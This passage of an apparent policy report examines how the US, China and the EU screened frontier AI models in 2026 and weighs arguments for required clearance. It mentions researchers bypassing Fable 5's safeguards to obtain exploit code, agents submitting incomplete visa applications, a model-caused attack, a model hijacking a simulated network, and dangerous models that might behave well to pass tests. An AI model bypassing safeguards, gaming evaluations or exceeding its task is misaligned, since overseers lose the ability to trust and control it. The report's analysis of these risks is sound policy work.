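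## Screening already practised in the United States, China and the EU

No American law requires permission to release a model, but in June 2026 the US government made Anthropic switch off its two newest models and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its own. China has required a form of permission for public chatbots since 2023. The European Union lets developers release models first, but since August 2026 it has been able to restrict them afterwards.

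### The order of 2 June

President Trump's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the NSA would then decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that this gave the final decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to a model that could help someone grow a virus but was poor at hacking.

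Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government and the developer would choose together. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14.

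Under one clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This is narrower than a promise not to license them, and another clause preserves all of agencies' existing powers under other laws. The order also gives nobody a right to sue the government over it, so if officials used another law to stop a release, the developer could not enforce the first clause in court.

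### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company worked with the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers before the launch, together spending thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards.

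At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to have a licence before any foreign person, including its own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

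The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security tell a single company privately that it needs an export licence. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but their formal approval isn't required for these letters. The rule cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for concern, and called a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

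It is also doubtful that using a chatbot counts as an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, but only if the technology itself is released. Someone using Fable 5 gets answers to questions but never sees the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The department's best reply is probably that foreign companies could distil the model from its answers, as Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies do. But the export rules exempt the machine-readable form of a program from this kind of control, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

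An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The department withdrew it at the end of June, so the courts may never decide whether it was lawful.

The government's stated reason was that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. Anthropic replied that the letter contained no details, and that officials had described only a possible way around Fable's safeguards. This was the Amazon finding, in which researchers got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

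Anthropic's tests are good evidence that this finding gave attackers little they did not already have, but they do not show whether someone might find a better method. Fable 5 had the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its filters, so officials had reason to worry about a weakness in those filters even if the first example was harmless.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision before a House committee in July. A member asked about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm the report, but said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. Members of Congress had already requested the legal basis and the technical evaluation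 in a June letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

### The terms of return

On 26 June the Commerce Department let named organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

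Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security. It trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is unclear what standard Fable 5 had failed to meet.

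Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for reimposing them and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The letter also left other developers uncertain, because the commitments bound only Anthropic. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

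### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. OpenAI wrote that it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand. At the government's request, it released the model first to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials.

Press accounts described a larger role for the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the government had to clear customers before they could use the model. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that customers were approved one by one and called this the first American frontier launch with a government-managed access list. According to TechSpot (2026), two White House offices had raised concerns, and the administration wanted intelligence agencies to look for threats before criminals and hostile governments could get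 the model. TechSpot could not establish what made a customer eligible.

Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI began the general release on 9 July, after the administration approved it. The restriction had lasted 13 days. A short period of partner access is a fairly ordinary precaution, and OpenAI might have chosen something similar anyway. But because the government had requested the restriction rather than ordering it, neither OpenAI nor an excluded customer had a formal decision to challenge.

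### The August framework

Officials finished the voluntary testing framework in early August and went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry could not find out which models the framework covered, what thresholds it used or who the trusted partners were.

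Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since hackers might learn from public test questions which attacks the NSA considers useful. But the government could have kept the questions secret and still published its timetable, the level of ability that mattered and a way to dispute the result.

Smaller developers were unhappy because they had to plan around rules they had not seen but their largest competitors had. A start-up could not tell whether its next model would be covered, or whether it could become a trusted partner and get early access to other companies' models.

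### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September six companies signed the White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. The controls are supposed to monitor for cyber, biological and chemical threats during training and deployment, and to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

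Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, the task force headed by Jay Clayton. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found that the accord did not seem to be legally binding, and that nothing released by the time of publication gave the task force a role in enforcing it.

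The task force soon began instructing companies anyway. When it started work in October, it told AI labs to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That month it emerged that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. According to MeriTalk, Clayton said officials had immediately told the company to help those affected and prevent a repeat.

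The companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, form the internal teams and announce how each will put its controls in place. They have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for those controls, according to Channel NewsAsia. An auditor hired on time could therefore spend its first month without agreed minimum standards to audit against. The published terms do not provide for delaying a release if the auditor finds a serious problem.

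### Dean Ball's argument and the administration's answer

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, thinks the June order created an involuntary licensing system in practice. He argued this in *What Should Be Done*, published in late June in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, with a note that it did not represent the views of OpenAI. He cited the suspension of Fable 5 and the restriction on GPT-5.6. In both cases, a company could not sell its model widely until officials were satisfied.

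Ball accepted that the security risks were serious and that the government had to act. His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission. Few of the senior officials now making decisions had worked on AI policy before, and none that he knew of had experience with frontier AI. CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos Preview appeared. If so, Kessler's suggestion that CAISI supplied an independent assessment is harder to accept, although a few people could still have done the work.

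The administration let both models return to general sale by 9 July, weeks before it finished the August framework. Ball had predicted that, without a safety standard, officials would refuse every request for a general release. They were evidently willing to approve releases without a published standard, which makes the system less restrictive than he feared but no easier to predict.

The administration says that developers cooperate voluntarily and that it acted against Anthropic because of a specific national security risk. Sriram Krishnan, the senior White House AI adviser until the end of June, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", according to TechCentral. Kessler presented the June order as the current framework and expected the government to develop more rules for frontier releases. He also told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our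 disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the framework.

That last remark largely concedes Ball's point. A company can decline a request, but officials have shown that they can take its best product off the market in an evening. The administration's strongest defence is that it openly used this power against only one company and gave it up after 18 days. A real licensing system would apply to every covered model, and there is no public evidence that the administration's did.

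### What a statute would have changed

A licensing law could have given companies rights at each step that they did not have in 2026. The details would depend on how Congress wrote it, but a reasonable version might have included these:

| Step | Notice | Criteria | Deadline | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order | A written decision that a model is covered | A public threshold, with secret test questions | Testing ends on a fixed day | Review of the decision to cover a model |
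| Fable 5 suspension | Written reasons, given with the order or soon after | A stated level of harm, beyond what rival models already allow | The order lapses unless renewed | A hearing within days |
| GPT-5.6 restriction | A formal decision in place of a request | Public rules for choosing partners | A fixed end to the restricted period | Review for the developer and excluded customers |
| August framework | A public draft and time for comments | Published standards for passing | Regular dates for revision | Court review of the rules |
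| September accord | Published audit findings | Common standards before audits begin | Dates with penalties for missing them | A way to dispute an auditor's finding |

Under Anthropic's October draft bill, the Amazon finding would probably not have persuaded a judge to halt Fable 5. Under prior approval, a cautious regulator might never have allowed the model's 9 June launch. A statute would have forced officials to explain their decisions, but it would not necessarily have kept the model on sale.

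Congress would also have to deal with officials' existing export-control powers, which TechCentral notes would remain in place under a new standards body. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, warned that the order had become "a standing policy tool" for use against any inconvenient company. The export law has a process for identifying emerging technologies, with public notice and review by several agencies, and members of Congress asked in their letter whether the department had followed it. A careful approval process would give companies little protection if an official could avoid it by sending a letter under another law.

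There is a case for letting officials act before a hearing. If the Amazon researchers had found a simple way to unlock all of Mythos 5's capabilities, waiting two weeks would have been reckless. A statute could allow an immediate order and require the government to defend it in court a few days later.

### China's filing system

Since August 2023, a company in China has had to pass a security assessment and file with the government before launching a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. As with the American framework, the requirement is stricter in practice than its legal name, "filing", suggests, because the company normally has to wait until the Cyberspace Administration of China accepts the filing.

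The company first runs its own tests on the model and sends the results to the regulator's provincial office. Officials there check the documents and put test questions to the model, and the national regulator can then test it again.

A technical document from 2024, which became the basis for a national standard the next year, lists 31 risks. Many concern political content, such as inciting people to overthrow the state. Others include discrimination, breaches of privacy, stolen trade secrets and unreliable answers in areas such as medicine. The main tests under the 2024 document are:

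- The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer.
- It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions that it *should* answer.
- People check at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

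A company knows from this roughly what it has to achieve, which no American developer knew in June 2026. The limit on unnecessary refusals is also a good idea, because without one a developer can pass a safety test by making its model refuse almost everything. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 made the model less useful for ordinary work.

But a model could give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. That failure rate may be tolerable for offensive or politically awkward answers, but it is far too high for instructions that could start a pandemic. The tests also do not measure how well a model could carry out a cyberattack. The filing rule applies only to services for the public in mainland China, so a company can train a powerful model and use it internally without filing.

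Companies can usually expect to wait several months for approval. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 and opened it to the general public on 31 August, about two weeks after the rules took effect. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials were testing models with large numbers of questions, many of them about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one company said its model failed the first time for unclear reasons. The company asked others what to change and passed on the second attempt, after a process that took months. Developers may therefore have to guess what officials want, even when standards are published.

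The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025. It therefore accepted about 400 in 2025, or between one and two every working day. A service that only connects to a model already on file can use a quicker registration process. A government can thus screen AI services in large numbers when it relies heavily on the companies' own tests. It is unclear from these figures how strict the screening is, because the regulator does not publish how many companies failed or gave up.

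### The European Union's power to restrict a model

The EU's AI Act does not require approval for general-purpose models, but since August 2025 developers of new models have had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the same threshold that Anthropic later proposed. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that they will. They must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

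A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. A developer that follows the code sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks by the day the model goes on the market, with a short extension in some cases. The Office gets much of the information that a licensing agency would want, but the developer can release the model without waiting for a response.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer. If the documents are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict sales of the model, or withdraw it. A developer that ignores this request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50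 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

The procedure for using this power to block is fairly clear. The Commission must give its reasons and normally allow the developer at least ten working days to reply before it acts, although it can skip the reply period in an emergency. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to obey the American order and no hearing beforehand. The disadvantage of the European procedure is that a dangerous model may remain on sale during the investigation.

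### Speed, predictability and political use

The American cases suggest that export controls can stop a hosted model faster than any of the proposed laws would. Officials also approved two important models within three weeks, so an informal system can be quick. But that speed probably depended on high-level attention. The Commerce Secretary personally negotiated over Fable 5, which he could not do for every model. China's system handles far more services, but many are small, so the number it handles is weak evidence of how long it takes to examine a frontier model properly.

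On paper, European developers have the most predictable rules, since they know their duties, the possible penalties and their right to reply. This advantage is largely untested, because by early December the Commission had held its powers for only four months. In China, the pass marks are published, but a company that fails may not know why. American companies faced a shutdown, a customer list, a secret framework and a voluntary accord in less than four months, although the law did not change.

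Political use of screening is easiest to see in China, where the government openly tests whether a model's answers meet its political requirements. The same office checks for discrimination and for criticism of the state, and a company must satisfy it on both. A law limited to biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control would give officials less room to use screening politically, as long as they could not add subjects themselves.

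The American evidence is more ambiguous. The administration had targeted Amodei, and Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick addressed his final letter to another Anthropic executive. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes a wider suspicion that senior officials were choosing favourites for personal and political reasons. But the administration also restricted OpenAI, whose president later signed the White House accord, and it restored Anthropic's models once the two sides agreed on terms. These facts do not establish political punishment, but they show why a company might fear it, since officials never published a standard that would let outsiders compare the two cases.

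The order also gave foreign governments reason to worry, because it cut off some American allies that were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Just Security points out that, a week before the order, Trump had issued a memorandum demanding that no company be able to disable AI systems on which American forces depend. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation relying on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight".

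It is also unclear whether any of this screening prevented serious harm. During the suspension, weaker models that could reproduce the Amazon demonstration remained available, so an attacker who wanted only that ability did not need Fable 5. The government has shown the public no evidence of a greater danger, though it may hold some that is classified. The Chinese tests mostly concern content and the American cases concerned hacking, so neither provides much evidence on whether an agency could recognise a model that would help someone build a biological weapon or escape its developer's control.

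## The argument for required clearance

The case for making developers wait for clearance depends on five premises:

1. Some AI models could contribute to mass harm.
2. Nobody can undo part of that harm after release.
3. Developers bear too little of the harm to take enough care on their own.
4. Testing separates more dangerous models from less dangerous ones well enough to act on.
5. Clearance does better than liability, disclosure or monitoring after release.

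If all five claims are true, a government should require clearance for the most capable models. Someone who accepts the first three but rejects the fourth has good reason to worry about AI, but no reason to trust an agency's verdict on a particular model.

### Whether models could contribute to mass harm

The best support for the first premise comes from hacking tests, such as the one in which Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated corporate network. The British government, which does not sell AI models, ran that test.

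Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, relies instead on what the companies believe. He told the AP that the companies are warning everyone there is a good chance human life will end if they succeed in building superintelligence, and he compared this to Russian roulette. Amodei said in 2025 that AI's future had a one in four chance of going "really, really badly". These statements are weaker evidence than a test because nobody can check them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* suggests that the labs have used rogue agents partly as a marketing tool.

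The first premise is about mass harm, which can fall far short of human extinction. A cyberattack that closed hospitals across a country would count, and so would an engineered outbreak that killed thousands of people. The premise therefore doesn't depend on the extinction warnings that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects. In September 2026 he put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at 0% and called such predictions "not grounded in science", according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. He was replying to Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who had written that AI developers believe the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

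A better objection is that no AI model has yet caused harm on that scale, and that beginners with AI did no better than the others in the 2026 laboratory trial. Supporters can reply that the trial was too small to be conclusive, and that requiring a catastrophe as proof would defeat the purpose of a rule meant to prevent the first one. The premise is therefore better supported for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

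### What release makes permanent

A developer cannot recall published weights, and withdrawing a hosted model does not remove instructions that users have already copied. If someone made a virus with those instructions, it would keep spreading after the model was withdrawn. Millions of people died of COVID-19 even though vaccines were developed exceptionally fast. The United States authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

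The usual objection to required clearance is that delay also causes permanent harm. If a model would help researchers find a new medicine, some patients may die while an agency examines the model. Supporters reply that an agency can end a mistaken delay as soon as it learns of the mistake, whereas the harm from a mistaken release may be impossible to remedy. This reply is persuasive when the delay is short and the risk is a pandemic, but much less so for a hosted model whose main danger is cyberattacks that cause damage defenders can repair.

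Amodei's June essay mentions another difficulty, the *Collingridge dilemma*, in which people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Supporters of clearance take this as a reason to act early. But an agency also knows least about how people will use a model before its release. A limited first release would reduce this problem.

### Why a developer might take too little care

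A company cannot fully pay for a catastrophe if the damages exceed its assets. It goes bankrupt, the victims share what is left, and the shareholders lose only their investment. Lawyers call such a company *judgment-proof* because the victims will never collect the rest, even if a court orders the company to pay it.

Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets, and its new model has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. A safeguard costing $800 million would halve that chance.

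- For society, the safeguard saves an average of 0.5% × $1 trillion = $5 billion, so it is well worth buying.
- For the company, which can lose at most $100 billion, it saves an average of 0.5% × $100 billion = $500 million, so it is a waste of money.

A company that considered only its own finances would release the model without the safeguard, even if the courts worked perfectly and made it pay everything it had.

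The nuclear industry has had this problem. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, the Japanese government had to rescue the plant's owner, Tepco. In 2016 officials estimated the compensation alone at 7.9 trillion yen, or roughly $70 billion. Japanese law had required 120 billion yen of cover for the plant, about 1.5% of that amount.

#### Huang's case for existing law

On 15 September 2026, at a conference held by the software company Salesforce, Huang said, "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations." Earlier in the same keynote, Amodei had argued for slowing AI down, according to *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce* (Stanciuc, 2026). Huang later told CBS News that existing laws on product liability and unauthorised entry were sufficient and that officials should apply them first.

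His position is less absolute than the slogan. He said in June that AI needed some government regulation and safety standards, Fortune (2026) reported. CNA's *AI firms should not get regulatory waivers, Nvidia CEO says on podcast* reports that on 23 September he accepted rules for particular products, such as robotaxis, but thought that labs asking for new regulation should not also ask for relief from antitrust or product liability law. A week later he signed the voluntary White House accord.

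Liability has advantages. A court does not have to predict what a model will do, and a developer that fears a lawsuit has a reason to look for dangers that no official has thought of. Liability suits the attack on Hugging Face well because the victim knows who was responsible and OpenAI can afford to pay for the damage. Huang also argues that the labs are "companies with agency", free to hold back any product they consider unsafe.

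The developer's incentive to buy the safeguard also depends on the liability rule. It can be stronger under *negligence*, where the developer pays for the harm only if it was careless, than under *strict liability*, where it pays even if it was careful. In the example above, going without the safeguard would cost the company an average of 1% × $100 billion = $1 billion in damages. Under negligence, buying it would cost $800 million and remove the liability, so the company would buy it. But this works only if a court would later agree that the safeguard was required, and if the victims could trace the harm to the model. Tracing it may be hard, because someone who releases a virus is unlikely to say which chatbot helped.

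Huang's argument is weakest for the worst case. He said that if labs could not contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down", because the damage to humanity would be too great. Lawsuits usually follow harm, so someone would need authority to close a lab beforehand, which looks a lot like the power he says is unnecessary. He also has an interest in the outcome, because Nvidia sells the chips that labs use to train and run models. He told CBS News that unsafe products would reduce Nvidia's value. That does give the company a reason to care about safety, but Nvidia too can lose no more than it is worth.

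#### Whether insurance closes the gap

Insurance can increase how much a company is able to pay. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI risks, puts the limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion. He found that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could almost certainly pay that much themselves, but that many start-ups probably could not. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, but his figures date from mid-2025 and both companies have grown a great deal since.

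For the developer in the example, $20 billion of cover would not be enough to make the safeguard worth its cost. If the insurer noticed the safeguard and lowered the premium to match, the developer would save another 0.5% × $20 billion = $100 million. That would bring its total saving to $600 million, which is less than the safeguard costs.

In a change from his earlier argument, Trout thinks the race for market share, overconfident founders, and rivals' ability to benefit from safety research without paying for it matter more than a shortage of money. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if his company had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. If Trout is right, the third premise applies even to developers rich enough to pay, though bankruptcy is a smaller part of the reason.

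His earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), proposed copying the liability rules for nuclear power. Developers would be strictly liable for certain AI catastrophes and would have to carry insurance. Their liability would be capped, so that insurers could cover it, and exclusive, so that victims could not sue anyone else. Exclusive liability would answer Lorica's question of how a court should divide blame between a model's developer and a company that deployed the model badly. But it would also give the deploying company less reason to be careful.

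Lorica also doubts that insurers can price a risk with so little history. In a later paper, Trout recommends a specialised insurer, ideally a *mutual*, which its customers own. A mutual for a few large developers would make each one pay towards the others' disasters, so each would want the others inspected. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through a *captive*, an insurer the developer owns.

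According to Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, compulsory insurance tends to make companies more careful when insurers can observe how careful they are, and less careful when insurers cannot. An AI insurer would therefore have to examine models and safeguards, and would face the same testing problems as a regulator. If the law also barred developers from releasing models without insurance, an insurer could block a release by refusing cover, which would make compulsory insurance a private form of clearance rather than an alternative to it.

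### How often a regulator would be wrong

The fourth premise does not require perfect tests, only tests good enough to improve a regulator's decisions. An invented example shows how good they need to be. Say that 5% of submitted models are dangerous, and that the test catches 80% of the dangerous ones but wrongly fails 10% of the rest. For 1,000 models, the results would be:

| Result | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
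|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Fail | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

About 1.2% of the models that pass are dangerous (10 ÷ 865), compared with about 30% of those that fail (40 ÷ 135). So most of the models that fail are harmless, even though the test is right about nine times in ten. There are 19 times as many harmless models as dangerous ones, so even a small error rate among the harmless models produces a lot of errors.

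An agency that examined 20 models a year would wrongly fail about two of them and let a dangerous one through about once every five years.

A developer could fairly complain that its failed model is probably safe. Whether the agency should block it anyway depends on the cost of each mistake. If *p* is the chance that a model is dangerous, blocking it is the better choice when

*p* × (cost of releasing a dangerous model) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of blocking a harmless one)

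For a model that fails, *p* is about 30%, so blocking is better if a wrong release costs more than 2.4 times as much as a wrong block. For a model that passes, blocking is better only if a wrong release costs more than 85.5 times as much. If a wrong block costs $1 billion in lost sales and benefits, this gives three outcomes:

| Average cost of releasing a dangerous model | Best decision |
|---|---|
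| $2 billion | Release every model, even those that fail |
| $10 billion | Release the models that pass and block those that fail |
| $100 billion | Block every model, even those that pass |

The middle figure, $10 billion, would fit a dangerous model with a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. If the chance were 10%, the average cost would be $100 billion, and a pass on this test would not be reassuring enough to approve the model. The test is useful over a wide range of costs, but in the first and third cases the agency would make the same decision whatever the result, so it would gain nothing by testing.

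The sceptic's best reply is that nobody knows what share of models are dangerous or what share of those the test would catch. If only 1% of models were dangerous, about 7.5% of those that failed the test would be dangerous, and blocking them would be worthwhile only if a wrong release did more than 12 times as much harm as a wrong block. The catch rate could also be much lower than 80%, particularly if dangerous models recognise the test and behave well. At a catch rate of 20%, about 4.5% of the models that pass would be dangerous, compared with 5% of all models, so the agency would learn almost nothing from a pass.

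Supporters can answer that an agency has more options than blocking or releasing a model. It could test the failed models again. If the second test were equally good and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 42 of the 135 models would fail twice, and 77% of those would be dangerous. The agency would then clear about 86 harmless models, but also 8 dangerous ones. It could reduce that risk by restricting models with mixed results to vetted customers while it gathered more evidence. The errors may not be independent, though, because similar tests could misjudge the same model.

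The premise is therefore most convincing for skills that a tester can see directly, such as breaking into a network, and least convincing for loss of control, where a dangerous model might be the one most likely to pass the tests.

### Clearance compared with the alternatives

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four things that affect whether society does better with liability or with regulation. They give a mixed answer for AI:

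- **Knowledge.** Developers know more about their models than officials do, which favours liability because it leaves the choice of precautions to them. Amodei also concedes that regulators often lack the information they need.
- **Ability to pay.** This favours regulation for harms larger than a developer's assets, but not for smaller ones.
- **The chance of escaping a lawsuit.** This favours regulation when an attacker can hide which model helped, as in many cyberattacks.
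- **Administrative cost.** This favours liability, since courts act only when someone has been harmed, while an agency has to examine every covered model.

So clearance works better for rare, very large harms, and liability works better for ordinary ones. A government can use both, as the United States does in aviation, where the FAA approves aircraft designs and passengers' families can still sue after a crash.

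Disclosure is cheaper than clearance, and it works well when the people who read the reports are also the ones at risk. A hospital that learns a model gives poor medical advice can switch to another model. But the victims of an engineered virus were never customers, so they could not have protected themselves by switching. Trout makes a similar distinction for insurance and sees much less need for insurance when a product harms its own users, because the market already gives the company a reason to be careful.

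Monitoring after release gives the best evidence of how a model behaves in real use. A developer can notice suspicious requests, close the accounts that sent them and improve its filters. This works well for the many small harms that no test would have predicted. But it cannot help once someone outside the company has the weights, and it may be too late if the first successful misuse is a catastrophe.

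#### Regulating uses instead of models

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that society should deal with harm mainly where people use models. Their 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* gives the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends a convincing email to steal a password. A salesman and a thief may ask a model for a persuasive email in the same words, so the model can't tell them apart. An email provider is better placed to stop the fraud because it can check evidence such as the sender's history and the link in the message.

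*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) extends this into a general preference for *resilience*, meaning defences that limit the damage whichever model caused it. It opposes trying to stop powerful AI from spreading, partly because this would leave control with a few companies and make society more vulnerable if one of them failed. Lorica similarly prefers applying existing laws to AI within each industry, and Huang would leave it to the car safety regulator to fill gaps in the rules for robotaxis.

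This objection to the fifth premise is strong when the user is a hospital, bank or carmaker, because these already have regulators and a lot to lose. It is weaker when the user is a criminal, who will not apply for permission, but officials can sometimes control something else the criminal needs. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check requests for dangerous sequences. Such checks would also help against foreign and stolen models, which American clearance would not cover.

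But a determined attacker needs only one supplier that does not check, and hospitals can't quickly fix all their old software. Clearance could give these defences time to improve. Rules on use would also do little about a model that acts harmfully without any user intending it, as in the July attack on Hugging Face. A rule on public release would not have covered that attack either.

The fifth premise therefore holds only for harms that are very large, hard to reverse and likely to fall on people who never chose to use the model. It does not support a regulator that would judge models on bad legal advice or biased hiring.

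### A government pass as false assurance

Clearance could make people less safe if they trusted it too much. A bank that connected a cleared model to its payment systems might skip its own tests. Officials who had approved a model might be slow to admit they had missed something. The FAA, for example, let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash. In the worked example, a passing model still has a 1.2% chance of being dangerous, but "approved by the government" suggests a risk much closer to zero.

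Supporters can reply that people already rely on the companies' own assurances, which are hardly more trustworthy. An agency could also reduce the problem by issuing a more limited certificate that names the risks it tested for, the model version, the safeguards in place and the date the clearance expires. This would help professional buyers, who read such documents, but most of the public would hear only that the model had passed.

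Clearance could also weaken the developer's legal responsibility. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that FDA approval of a medical device blocked many state lawsuits claiming the device was unsafe. The next year, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a patient sue over the warning label on an FDA-approved drug. The results differed partly because Congress had expressly overridden some state requirements for devices but not for prescription drugs. An AI clearance law could specify that approval is no defence in court. Without that clause, a developer whose model passed might have less reason to look for faults the testers missed.

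## Delay, cost and competition

Required clearance also takes time, and AI models go out of date far faster than aircraft do. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks which model scores highest on its Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 held first place for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By June 2026 the lead had changed 17 times, and the median time in first place was about seven weeks.

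### How much a review would delay a release

A 30-day review would take up about 60% of a typical 49-day lead. The 90-day period in the rejected May draft of Trump's order would have lasted nearly twice as long as that lead.

Those figures assume that one developer waits while its rivals do not. If every developer released a month later, each model would still lead for about seven weeks, and the whole sequence would move back by a month. Each developer's main loss would then be the cost of tying up its money for another month, which is about $8 million for a model that cost $1 billion to develop, with capital costing 10% a year. Customers would always be using slightly older models. The top score rose by 11.3 points in the 259 days between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, so a 30-day delay would leave the public about 1.3 points behind.

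The index also makes the lead look more decisive than it is, because Epoch AI counts a model as the new leader if it beats the top score by any amount. Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 in June 2026 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, so Fable 5 never led on this measure. That 0.3-point gap is well within the margin of error, and few customers would choose a model because of it.

When a review starts can matter more than how long it takes. Suppose a developer spends 28 days on its own final tests, and the outside review takes 30:

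| When the review starts | Extra delay | Share of a seven-week lead |
|---|---|---|
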